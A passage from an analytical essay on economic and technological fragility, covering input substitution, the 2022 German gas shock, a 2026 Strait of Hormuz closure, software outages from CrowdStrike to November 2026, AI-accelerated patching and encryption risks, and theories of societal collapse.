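Most real cases lie between these two. Economists measure them with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0.1, for example, a doubling of the input's price leads firms to use only about 7% less of it relative to other inputs. If a share *q* of the input remains, a standard formula gives output as a share of its old level:

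(0.04 × q^r + 0.96)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

| Elasticity σ | Output lost if 10% of the input is missing | Output lost if 30% is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 0.04 | 1.6% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 7% | 28% |
| 0 | 10% | 30% |

Even very limited substitution prevents most of the damage from a small shortage. With σ at 0.1, losing a tenth of the input reduces output by much less than 1%. But substitution helps less as the shortage grows, and tripling the shortage makes the loss about ten times larger.

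Substitution also gets easier with time. A driver cannot replace a petrol car on the day petrol prices rise, but may buy an electric one the next year. Stocks are useful mainly because they cover the period when people have few alternatives. Carvalho and colleagues estimated that Japanese firms could replace one supplier's goods with another's to some extent, but could not easily make up for missing materials with more labour or machinery.

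The same arithmetic applies to AI services, which may be a small share of an organisation's costs and still be hard to do without. If a hospital spends 1% of its budget on software that writes up doctors' notes and the software fails, doctors can type the notes themselves. If the hospital spends the same 1% on software that assigns beds, staff and operating theatres, and nobody has done that job by hand for years, a failure could cancel most of a day's operations. An outage also removes all of an input at once, and with any σ below 1 the formula then gives an output of zero. During an outage, an organisation needs a second supplier or a manual method it can start using immediately.

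### Germany without Russian gas

Germany became a test of these ideas in 2022. Russia had supplied about 55% of Germany's gas imports in 2021, and after the invasion of Ukraine, Germans argued about whether they could manage without Russian gas. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that a sudden stop could destroy the economy. *What if?* (2022), by Rüdiger Bachmann, David Baqaee and colleagues, estimated that Germany would lose between 0.5% and 3% of its output. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such models.

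Other forecasts were much worse. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, expected a loss of up to about 5%. The IMK, an economic institute with links to the trade unions, expected more than 6%, and the economist Tom Krebs thought the loss could reach 12%. The forecasters disagreed mostly about how easily firms could find substitutes. The pessimists pointed out that glass furnaces can run only on gas and that many other firms depend on chemicals made from it.

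Germany never imposed an embargo, but Russia began to reduce deliveries in June and closed its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Over the next winter Germans used about a fifth less gas than usual, while total output fell by about 1% at most. Energy-intensive industries shrank by roughly a fifth, but their customers found other sources for the products, even where the factories could not replace gas. Fertiliser companies, for instance, closed some of their own ammonia plants, which use a lot of gas, and imported ammonia instead.

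The low forecasts did better. The test was imperfect, though, because the stop was gradual and came several months later than in the forecasts. The winter was mild, the government set aside up to €200 billion to soften the rise in prices, and Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG) in less than a year. Krebs and Isabella Weber later argued that output had fallen about 4% below its earlier trend, which would be a much larger loss than a comparison with the previous year suggests. It is hard to say how much of that gap came from gas, since Germany's exporters had other problems too.

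Germany also succeeded partly because European buyers outbid Pakistan and Bangladesh for shipments of LNG in 2022. Both countries suffered long power cuts.

### When Hormuz closed and how far it reopened

The Strait of Hormuz connects the Persian Gulf to the open sea. Investment Executive's *IMF expects world economy to grow a sluggish 3% this year* (2026) says a fifth of the world's crude oil and natural gas passes through it. For gas, that share applies only to the trade in liquefied natural gas. Most gas never travels by ship, so the strait normally carries only about 3% of all the gas the world uses.

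The sequence below comes mainly from a log of events in Strategic Energy Map's *Energy infrastructure news* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack Iran, and Iran closes the strait |
| 8 April | A ceasefire begins |
| 17 June | The United States and Iran sign an interim agreement, and more tankers return |
| 27–28 June | Traffic falls sharply after renewed fighting |
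| 7–8 July | The truce collapses |
| 14 July | The United States begins a blockade of Iranian ports |
| 26 September | President Trump rejects an Iranian offer to reopen the strait if the blockade ends |
| 1–2 December | Iran reports that several tankers have struck mines |

Reports from the summer of 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether the Strait of Hormuz had reopened. On 2 July, Arab News (2026), in *Strait of Hormuz reopens*, described the strait as open again after more than 100 days. In August, Iran was still preparing its conditions for reopening it, according to *Oil prices fall after Iran steps up truce efforts* (Al-Monitor, 2026).

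Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz recovered only partially after the April ceasefire, and the recovery lasted about three weeks. The ceasefire did not stop all the fighting (The Business Times, *Why restoring normal traffic through Hormuz won't be easy*, 2026). Tankers returned in larger numbers in mid-June (World Oil, *Hormuz reopening gains momentum as tankers resume transit*, 2026), but the main channel was still closed when traffic reached its highest level since the start of the war (Stephen N R, *Hormuz traffic hits post-war high, uncertainty persists*, 23 June 2026). Traffic fell sharply a few days later (Al-Monitor, *Traffic plummets through Strait of Hormuz after Iran, US trade fire*, 2026).

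Later figures differ because they measure different things. Schuler (2026), in *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*, reports that 308 ships crossed the strait in one week of November, about 65% fewer than before the war. Yet the Gulf's crude exports in October were only 18% below their pre-war level. The ship count covers ships of every kind and depends partly on American reports of ships that cross without broadcasting their position, while the export figure includes oil that leaves by pipeline. It is therefore fair to say that the strait was effectively closed for most of the period from February to June, and that by November much of the oil was getting out through or around it, though most ships still avoided it.

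### How the world replaced the missing oil

About 20 million barrels of oil a day normally pass through Hormuz, but world supply fell by much less than that. According to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026), which cites the International Energy Agency (IEA), world supply between March and September averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, a drop of 7% to 8%. Pipelines, ships that still crossed the strait and producers elsewhere made up the rest.

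Consumption fell by 5 million barrels a day in the second quarter and 3.8 million in the third, an average of 4.4 million. This covered a little more than half of the shortfall in supply, and stocks had to cover the rest, about 3.6 million barrels a day. The world had been adding 1.3 million barrels a day to storage in 2025, so it could cover part of this by stopping those additions. The other 2.3 million or so had to come out of existing stocks, which adds up to more than 400 million barrels over the six months. The periods do not match exactly, so these figures show only approximate proportions.

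The war came at a lucky time, when oil was plentiful, and would have done more harm in a year of scarce oil. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for February, published two weeks before the war, found that world oil stocks had grown by 477 million barrels in 2025 and by a further 49 million in January. China alone had added 111 million barrels of crude. Argus Media's *Supply surplus masks regional market tightness* (2025) reports that the IEA's figures implied a surplus of more than 3.8 million barrels a day for 2026.

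IEA members agreed to release a record 400 million barrels from their emergency stocks. Saudi Arabia sent oil to the Red Sea through its East-West pipeline, which can carry 7 million barrels a day. *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* (Pan, 2026) reports that China, the largest importer of crude, sharply reduced its imports and refinery output. This left more oil for other countries. Some shipowners risked crossing the strait. Their tankers shuttle through at night with tracking systems and mobile phones off, and transfer their oil to other ships in the Gulf of Oman, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Ship & Bunker's *Investors Break Oil Gains Pattern As Glut Signs Persist* (2026).

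Higher prices helped cause all this. North Sea crude rose from about $73 a barrel before the war to a peak of $136 in October, then fell to around $93 by mid-November. The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumed an average oil price of $95.74 for 2026, 31% above the pre-war price.

The effect on growth was small. In January the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast world economic growth of 3.3% in 2026. In April it cut this to 3.1%, assuming a short conflict, and warned that growth could fall to 2.5% in an adverse scenario. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) lowered the forecast to 3.0%. According to the Irish Examiner's *IMF: World has weathered energy shock* (2026), that forecast assumed the war would wind down in mid-July. The war escalated instead and went on much longer than the IMF had assumed in April, but its October forecast was again 3.1%,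 compared with growth of 3.5% in 2025.

The substitution formula gives a similar result. Before the war, the world spent roughly 2.4% of its output on oil. When the price rose by around 30%, people used about 4% less, which implies an elasticity of about 0.15. The formula then gives a direct loss of only about 0.1% of output, while an economy with no substitution would have lost 4%. The IMF's forecast has dropped by 0.2 points since January, which is much closer to the first figure. The true cost of the war was probably larger, because a boom in AI investment supported growth at the same time. But even if that boom hid another half a point, the loss would be far below 4%.

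### What the recovery has cost

The world growth rate can hide a great deal of hardship. If countries that produce 2% of the world's output lost a tenth of their income, world growth would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. Arab News reports that the UN's trade and development body expects the most vulnerable economies to face a longer and costlier recovery than others, and the IMF found in July that the war was hurting energy importers and vulnerable economies.

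The shortage has also moved to the fuels hardest to replace. Exports of refined products and liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) from the Gulf were still only about half their pre-war level in the autumn, according to Schuler. Diesel in Europe cost nearly $180 a barrel, 77% more than before the war. Lorries, tractors and backup generators run on diesel, and many poor households in Asia and Africa cook with LPG. Families that can no longer afford LPG may go back to burning wood, which economists would also count as substitution, even though it fills the kitchen with smoke.

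When rich countries outbid others for replacement cargoes, other countries can run short, as happened with LNG in 2022. A poor country with little foreign currency cannot keep bidding for long. For such a country, the closure could be a smaller version of what North Korea and Cuba went through when they lost most of their fuel imports in the 1990s. On the four-step scale, some importers may well have had a crisis, though the world as a whole has not.

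The alternative routes are dangerous as well as expensive. Naharnet's *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast but the situation is fragile* (2026) reports that 26 seafarers have died at work since the war began, and that analysts consider the present arrangements too costly and cumbersome to last. The war threatens both these routes and the strait. In September drones forced Saudi Arabia to shut the East-West pipeline for more than a week, and by the end of the month it was running at about half capacity. Oil that reaches the Red Sea must then pass through waters where Yemen's Houthis attack Saudi shipping.

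Oil stocks are the clearest sign that the world has been delaying the effects of the closure. Total stocks rose by 52 million barrels in October, but oil on ships rose by 86 million, so stocks on land must have fallen by about 34 million. Johnston (2026), in *Global Oil Data Deck (November 2026)*, describes inventories as still low and thinks oil prices in late November did not reflect the continuing danger. IEA countries plan to make another 71 million barrels available by the end of February, including 15 million barrels of diesel.

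IMF head Kristalina Georgieva took a similar view in September. "The energy shock is not over," she said, according to Gulf Industry, pointing to the reserves that governments still had to refill and to AI's growing demand for energy. The IEA expects supply to exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 2026. If all of that surplus went into emergency stocks, replacing the 471 million barrels would take about nine months. If another large interruption came before then, governments would have much smaller reserves to draw on than they had during the first.

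Analysts at the bank ING, whom Pan quotes, are more confident. They expect a growing surplus in 2027 and do not think prices will rise much further. The market has already absorbed months of attacks on tankers, which supports their view.

If oil consumption returned to its old path as soon as prices fell, the world would have used up its stocks and gained little from the time they provided. There are some signs of a more lasting change. A research institute at the Chinese state oil company CNOOC expects China's crude imports to recover in 2027 but stay below their 2025 record, and suggests that the country's oil demand may already have peaked. The IEA partly attributes the slow recovery in demand for road fuel to electric vehicles and better fuel efficiency. Having fewer cars that need petrol would make another closure of the strait less harmful. Refineries and LNG plants take longer to replace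 than cars, and Qatar has lost about 17% of its LNG capacity for three to five years.

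## Software failures from CrowdStrike to the outages of November 2026

Engineers fix most software faults within hours or days, whereas a damaged gas plant can take years to rebuild. But a fault in a program can stop every machine that runs it almost at once, which makes software the clearest example of common-mode failure. AI is making the problem worse by finding flaws in widely used programs faster than people can safely repair them.

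### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose Falcon program watches computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs partly in the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. Several times a day, CrowdStrike sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of attack.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent one of these files to Windows machines around the world. The file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read from the wrong part of memory and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon had never needed to read it. CrowdStrike's checking software was also designed for 21 items, and it approved the file.

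CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. No machine passed the fault to another, so the reproduction number, R, was zero, and cutting the machines off from each other would not have helped.

The damage was large because many of CrowdStrike's customers provide essential services. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, about one in twenty worldwide. Many family doctors in England could not open patient records, and emergency call lines failed in several American states. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals studied. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Health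 care and banking accounted for more than half of that.

Recovery was slow because technicians had to repair many machines by hand. They started each one in a special mode and deleted the file, often after typing a 48-digit key to unlock the disk. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of Windows machines with Falcon were running again by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July. Delta Air Lines had more trouble than its rivals because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up with the backlog of changes. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at $500 million.

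### NotPetya and the losses of customers

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 also began with a software update, but it then spread from machine to machine. Russian military hackers hid malicious code in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. The code moved through company networks using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows, and scrambled disks beyond repair. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw three months earlier, but the code could take passwords from a single unpatched computer and use them to get into patched ones.

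The attack soon spread from international companies' offices in Ukraine to their operations in other countries. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days. The only surviving copy of the database that controlled access to its network was on a server in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the attack. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion.

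Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), in *Pirates without Borders*, measured how far the losses spread by comparing customers of the stricken companies with similar firms that had other suppliers. The customers lost about $7.3 billion in profits, roughly four times the $1.8 billion that the stricken companies reported. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost more. Cash reserves and bank credit helped firms cope, much as inventories and substitutes did after the Japanese earthquake.

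Applying the same ratio to CrowdStrike would add more than $20 billion to the cost. That is probably too high, since most companies were working again within days and their customers' inventories would have covered much of the shortfall.

### Five outages in a week

The table draws mainly on *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and the accounts of each outage discussed below.

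| Date in November 2026 | Service | Stated cause | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | Microsoft 365 | Fault in a July update, exposed by heavy load | Just under 24 hours |
| 13 | US air traffic control | Faulty router installation | About 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug in a hardware system | Several hours |
| 17 | Apple Music, App Store, AppleCare | Internal update | Temporary |
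| 17–20 | Classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Patches to PHP, a programming language | About three days |

The Microsoft outage began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), which summarises Microsoft's final report, though some reports date it to 11 November.

Email and other Microsoft 365 services reach users through gateway servers. In July Microsoft updated these servers to fix an earlier problem, but the update introduced a new fault. Under heavy load, too many processes could wait for the same locked resource, until the server stalled. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines, while the fault was worse on newer ones. The company released the update gradually over several weeks,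 and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

On 12 November, the gateway that handles email was also carrying traffic from Teams, the chat and meetings service, because of a problem in Teams about 15 hours earlier. Almost 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, and it was the busiest time of day in North America. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, while its *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to planned maintenance. Microsoft says the gateway would have handled all three conditions without the fault.

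When a server stalled, the system sent its traffic to healthy servers, which made them more likely to stall too. This resembles the overloaded power lines described earlier. More than 80% of the servers were unresponsive in under two hours, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). Losing 14% of servers increases the traffic on each remaining server by about 16%, but losing 80% would multiply it by five. Microsoft had divided its servers into separate regional units, but another problem prevented the divisions from stopping the cascade.

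Restarted servers soon failed again under the waiting traffic. Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change that was several months old, so engineers had to write a new update to restore the old code.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) blames the next day's failure on the installation of a router in Arkansas (Associated Press, *FAA Ground Stop Caused by Faulty Router Installation, Officials Say*, 2026). Its network contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. L3Harris says that switching a circuit from copper wire to fibre made the problem worse, and that a flood of messages then overwhelmed the system (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). The network became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports.

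The FAA responded by stopping all departures, which kept the communications failure from becoming a safety disaster. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that controllers landed more than 4,000 planes without an incident (Gooding (2026), in *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that the FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day, though not all were due to the stop. Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, puts the number at nearly 20,000, which may include later days.

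The JPMorgan Chase outage hardly spread. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026), in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, report that customers of other banks had trouble mainly when sending money to Chase or receiving it from Chase. The payment network Zelle, which JPMorgan partly owns, said it was fully operational.

The NSA described its own problem as "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after staff patched PHP. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that the network was mostly back to normal by 20 November and that intelligence work at the agency's site in Georgia continued.

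### Coincidence, rushed repairs, old systems or AI-written code?

The government and the companies all say there is no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them, and nobody has produced any. The FBI's deputy director told Congress that the bureau had investigated from the first day and found no sign of malicious activity (Matishak, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, 2026). Adam Segal, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing* (2026), agrees that the public evidence suggests separate causes.

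Some commentators attribute the cluster of outages to chance. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes the journalist John Herrman, who called it a "lumpy coincidence". *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once* (Thompson, 2026) mentions the possibility that fear of AI has simply made the news media pay more attention to outages.

How surprising the cluster was depends on how often such outages normally happen. Suppose they occur independently of each other:

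| Average number of major outages | How often a week has five or more |
|---|---|
| One every two weeks | About once in 110 years |
| One a week | About once in 5 years |
| Two a week | Two or three times a year |

"Major outage" has no agreed definition, so it is hard to say which row is closest. The table shows that chance and a common cause are compatible. If hurried repairs doubled the rate from one outage a week to two, bad weeks would become about fourteen times as common without any outage causing another.

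The NSA outage is the best evidence that hurried repairs contributed to the outages, because researchers had used AI to find the PHP flaws that the agency was patching. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reports that Clayton also said many organisations were patching and upgrading old systems at the same time. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites a report that bank executives and NSA officials told lawmakers that rushed patching had contributed to some of the outages. If so, JPMorgan's outage may be one of them, but the bank has said only that it had a software bug.

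The evidence is weaker for the other cases. Microsoft's faulty update was a repair, but the company has not said what it was meant to fix, and it released the update gradually in July, so it was not rushing in November. The FAA was installing a router, and the purpose of Apple's update is unknown.

Neglected old systems explain the FAA outage better. L3Harris had moved just over 70% of the network from copper to fibre, so old and new equipment had to work together. The problem is common. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) cites a KPMG survey in which 40% of US technology leaders reported weekly disruptions caused by weaknesses in their basic systems. But age does not explain the Microsoft outage, since newer servers were more vulnerable to the fault.

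AI-written code is the explanation with the least evidence. In *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, the software engineer Tim Allen (2026) argues that companies have cut experienced staff and come to rely too much on AI. He admits that he has approved code he should have reviewed more carefully. These practices may well be making software worse, but that does not show that AI wrote the code that failed in November. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents". The FAA had expanded its use of an AI tool for managing air traffic a few days before its outage, but the transportation secretary denied that the tool was connected to core radar and tracking systems. Microsoft sells AI coding tools and the government promotes AI, so both have a reason to play down AI's role, but their accounts are detailed enough that other engineers could challenge them.

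The outages probably have a mixture of causes. Four of the five followed a change to a working system, and organisations are making more changes because AI is finding more flaws. The extra changes would make outages more common, even if they did not cause all five.

### Why everyone is patching at once

More than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year. Goldstein notes that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 more in November.

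Finding software flaws is now easier than fixing them. The AI company Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its models have found. VulnCheck counted 217 listed as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). By that count, about 4% had a confirmed fix.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded software flaws, and this share has barely changed. If the share stays the same while the number of recorded flaws doubles, attackers will exploit twice as many. At 1.4%, they would exploit about 1,400 of every 100,000 flaws.

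Organisations also have less time to react. Goldstein, who used to run technology for the city of Chicago, routinely waited before installing a patch to see whether it broke anything for others. He thinks this is no longer safe. After the PHP flaws became public in October, the NSA told organisations to patch immediately or go offline, and attackers were using the flaws within days. The cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth told Thompson that attackers have on average been using a flaw for seven days by the time a patch appears, though this average presumably covers only flaws that they do use. A patch can also help attackers, since they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and AI makes this faster.

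More patches mean more chances for something to break. If each patch independently has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, Manheim's formula for a system of many parts gives the chance of at least one outage in a month.

| Patches a month | Chance that each causes an outage | Chance of at least one outage in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 500 | 0.2%, because of hurried testing | 63% |
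| 500 | 0.01%, because of better testing | 5% |

The example somewhat overstates the problem, because suppliers often combine hundreds of fixes into one update. But if a combined update fails, it takes longer to find the fix responsible.

Leaving software unpatched also carries a risk. Suppose a flaw has a 1.4% chance of being one that attackers use, and that they break into one in a hundred of the organisations that left it open. Each unpatched flaw then gives an organisation a 0.014% chance of a break-in, about a seventh of the chance that the patch causes an outage. Patching is still worthwhile if a break-in would do more than about seven times as much harm as an outage. That might not be true for a café's website, but for a hospital, losing patient records permanently would be far worse than losing access to them for an afternoon.

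A faulty patch does the most harm to society when everyone installs it at once, because there may be nobody left to take over the work, as when banks all hold the same assets. Attackers can also hit everyone who shares a flaw, as in the NotPetya attack, so flaws found by AI could make many systems fail at once from the same cause, whether people patch or wait.

### Replacing encryption in a hurry

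Encryption may soon require an even larger change. Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret key without prior contact, and lets a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. Banks, websites, phones and power companies mostly rely on the same few methods. If attackers could forge the signatures on updates, they could do to many programs what Russian hackers did to M.E.Doc.

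Governments were already planning to replace these methods because a large quantum computer could break them. A 2024 draft plan from NIST, the US standards agency, would have phased out the most common ones by 2035. Around the start of December 2026, US officials urged organisations to move faster because of unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026).

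Because the discoveries are unpublished, it is hard to judge how much AI contributed to them. But AI is clearly speeding up attacks on encryption. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on very large numbers being hard to split into their prime factors. The public factoring record stood at 829 bits for more than six years. In September 2026, engineers using AI coding agents raised it to 862 bits and, 16 days later, to 896 (PostQuantum.com, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude*, 2026). Websites generally use keys of at least 2,048 bits, which are vastly harder to break, but some old devices still use 1,024-bit keys.

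Replacing encryption is harder than installing a patch because both ends of a connection must support the new method. Many devices, such as old industrial controllers, cannot be updated at all. Past changes have been slow. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a method used in digital signatures, was weaker than intended, but the main web browsers accepted it for websites until 2017.

Hurried changes have also caused trouble. When Google turned on an early quantum-resistant encryption method in its Chrome browser in 2024, some websites stopped loading because their equipment could not handle the longer opening message. That July, DigiCert, which issues the certificates that prove a website's identity, discovered a mistake in its checks. It gave customers 24 hours to replace more than 83,000 certificates, then gave some customers several more days because essential services would otherwise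 have gone offline. Fully changing encryption would affect billions of devices.

The new methods could share a weakness of their own, because most of them rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack that an AI model had found on some lattice problems. The attack would need a quantum computer. A panel of cryptographers concluded that it does not break the main US standards, but expects it to improve (Cryptography Incident Review Group, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). The panel still advised organisations to continue moving to the new methods.

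One way to reduce the risk is to use an old method and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both. If each had a 5% chance of failing within ten years, independently of the other, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. Major browsers already do this when they agree on keys. It requires more data and more code, and the code may contain bugs, but people don't have to rely entirely on the newer mathematics.

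### How much caution would cost

All five services that failed in November returned within about three days. *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage* (Mack, Casiano and Curto, 2026) reports that the bank solved its problem the same day. CrowdStrike's customers needed up to ten days, and some victims of NotPetya needed weeks or months. All of these were outages on the four-step scale. Software is easier to restore than transformers and gas plants because engineers can copy a working version as many times as they need, provided they still have one and their own computers and communications work.

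Staged updates would have prevented most of the damage in 2024. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have gone two hours without protection from one new kind of attack, which is a minor drawback. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them.

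Longer delays give attackers more time. An organisation with 500 patches a month can expect about seven of them to fix flaws that attackers will use, and waiting two weeks before installing any patch leaves each of those flaws open for an extra two weeks. Testing is also expensive. At two hours per patch, testing 500 patches would take 1,000 hours a month, or more than six full-time engineers, while testing 50 would take less than one. A large bank can afford six or more engineers for this, but a small hospital probably cannot. AI may reduce the cost by running the tests, although testing on the wrong machines would still have missed Microsoft's fault.

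That fault also shows the limits of releasing updates gradually. Microsoft released the July update in stages, and three months of normal use did not reveal the problem. Waiting longer would probably not have helped much, so the company needed better ways to contain the failure and undo an old change. Effective barriers between regions could have kept the outage from becoming global.

Matishak reports that Mullin wants companies to give the government more information about big patches before they take effect. Advance notice could help hospitals, banks and airlines avoid making risky changes on the same day. But if the information leaked, attackers could learn where to look before anyone had installed the patch.

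## Whether a new technology has ever brought down a society

The software failures of recent years ended within days or, at worst, months. Losses that last for generations are easier to find in older societies, and scholars have blamed new technology for a few of them. The main examples are infantry weapons in the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BC, muskets in New Zealand and steel axes in northern Australia. There is much less evidence about these cases than about a blackout, and in each one other things were going wrong at the same time.

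### Tainter and the rising cost of complexity

The best-known general theory of collapse gives technology only a supporting part. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, soldiers, specialists and rules, and somebody has to pay for them. The early solutions are cheap and useful, but later ones cost more and achieve less. In this invented example, each layer of administration costs 10:

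| Layers | Benefit of the newest layer | Total benefit | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 5 | 75 | 40 | 35 |

The fourth layer of administration still does some good, but less than it costs, and the society would be better off with two layers. By then the state has little in reserve for a bad harvest or an invasion, and a province may gain by breaking away. Tainter therefore thought collapse was often a sensible way to save money. He also thought a new technology or source of energy could postpone collapse by raising the returns on complexity again, as coal did for England when wood ran short.

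Rome was Joseph Tainter's most detailed case of collapse. Conquest paid for itself at first. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of Macedonia and stopped taxing their own citizens. Once the empire stopped growing, it had to pay for its army and officials out of each year's harvest, and emperors put less silver in the coins to cover emergencies. The denarius was almost pure silver under Augustus, but by AD 269 Roman silver coins contained less than 5% silver. Later emperors enlarged the army and the administration, taxes rose, and many peasants abandoned their land. By the fifth century, in Tainter's view, much of the population had little reason to defend the western empire.

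The debased coins show that the treasury was strained, but not that complexity caused the strain. A plague in the 160s and a stronger Persia in the third century would have strained any treasury. The currency also recovered, and the gold coin Constantine introduced kept its value for about seven centuries. Above all, the eastern half of the empire had much the same institutions and lasted until 1453. Tainter replied that the East was richer, and that it simplified its army and administration after losing much of its territory in the seventh century.

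That may be true, but the theory is hard to test because nobody has measured complexity or its returns independently of the outcome. A supporter can describe any state that survived as one that simplified in time. Roman and Palmer (2019) drew nearly the opposite lesson from Rome. In *Growth and Decline*, they modelled the size of the Roman army together with the debasement of the coins, and argued that preventing decline required a high degree of central control.

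### Infantry weapons and the end of the Bronze Age

Around 1200 BC, the Mycenaean kingdoms of Greece, the Hittite empire in what is now Turkey, and the trading city of Ugarit in Syria all came to an end. In a 1993 book, the historian Robert Drews blamed a change in warfare. *The end of the Bronze Age* (1994) reviews his book in detail.

According to Drews, the kingdoms relied on chariots as moving platforms for archers. Infantry mostly followed behind to finish off the wounded. The Hittite king brought 3,500 chariots to the battle of Kadesh, and a typical palace had a few hundred. They were expensive. By one estimate, a single team of horses needed eight to ten acres of good grain land, or about 2,400 to 3,000 acres for 300 teams.

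Then, Drews argued, men from outside the kingdoms realised that a crowd of foot soldiers could beat a chariot army. They threw javelins at the horses while running, which made them hard for archers to hit, and fought at close range with a long slashing sword that came from central or northern Europe. The kings had no large infantry of their own, so raiders could sack the richest cities within reach. In this account, the technology was a shock to states that had put nearly all their military spending into one system. They would have been robust yet fragile, able to withstand other chariot armies but not a cheaper kind of army.

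Drews made a good case against some rival explanations. Only about 3% of the known weapons from the twelfth century BC are iron, too few to support the popular idea that iron weapons defeated bronze ones. Earthquakes would have trapped more people and valuables in the ruins than have been found. He also doubted that drought was to blame, because palace records from Pylos in Greece show that shortly before the palace burned, women and children were receiving on average 128% of the calories they needed.

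His argument about drought looks weaker now. One palace's rations are weak evidence for conditions across the whole region, and COJS's *The End of the Bronze Age*, another review, cites evidence of very low water in the Nile, Tigris and Euphrates in the twelfth century BC. Manning and colleagues reported in 2023 that tree rings from central Turkey show a severe drought around 1198 to 1196 BC, around the time the Hittites abandoned their capital.

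The military evidence also fits poorly with Drews's argument. In 1208 BC a Libyan force with northern allies attacked Egypt. The Egyptians captured 9,111 swords, which shows that many infantry carried them, but the Egyptians won and killed about 10,000 of the attackers. Armies were also still using chariots centuries later. The Assyrians brought 2,002 when they invaded Syria in 853 BC, and faced 3,900. Chariot warfare did end in Greece, but perhaps because nobody there had the resources to maintain chariots once the palaces had gone. No surviving text describes raiders with javelins beating a chariot army, and Drews admitted that he had to guess how the armies fought.

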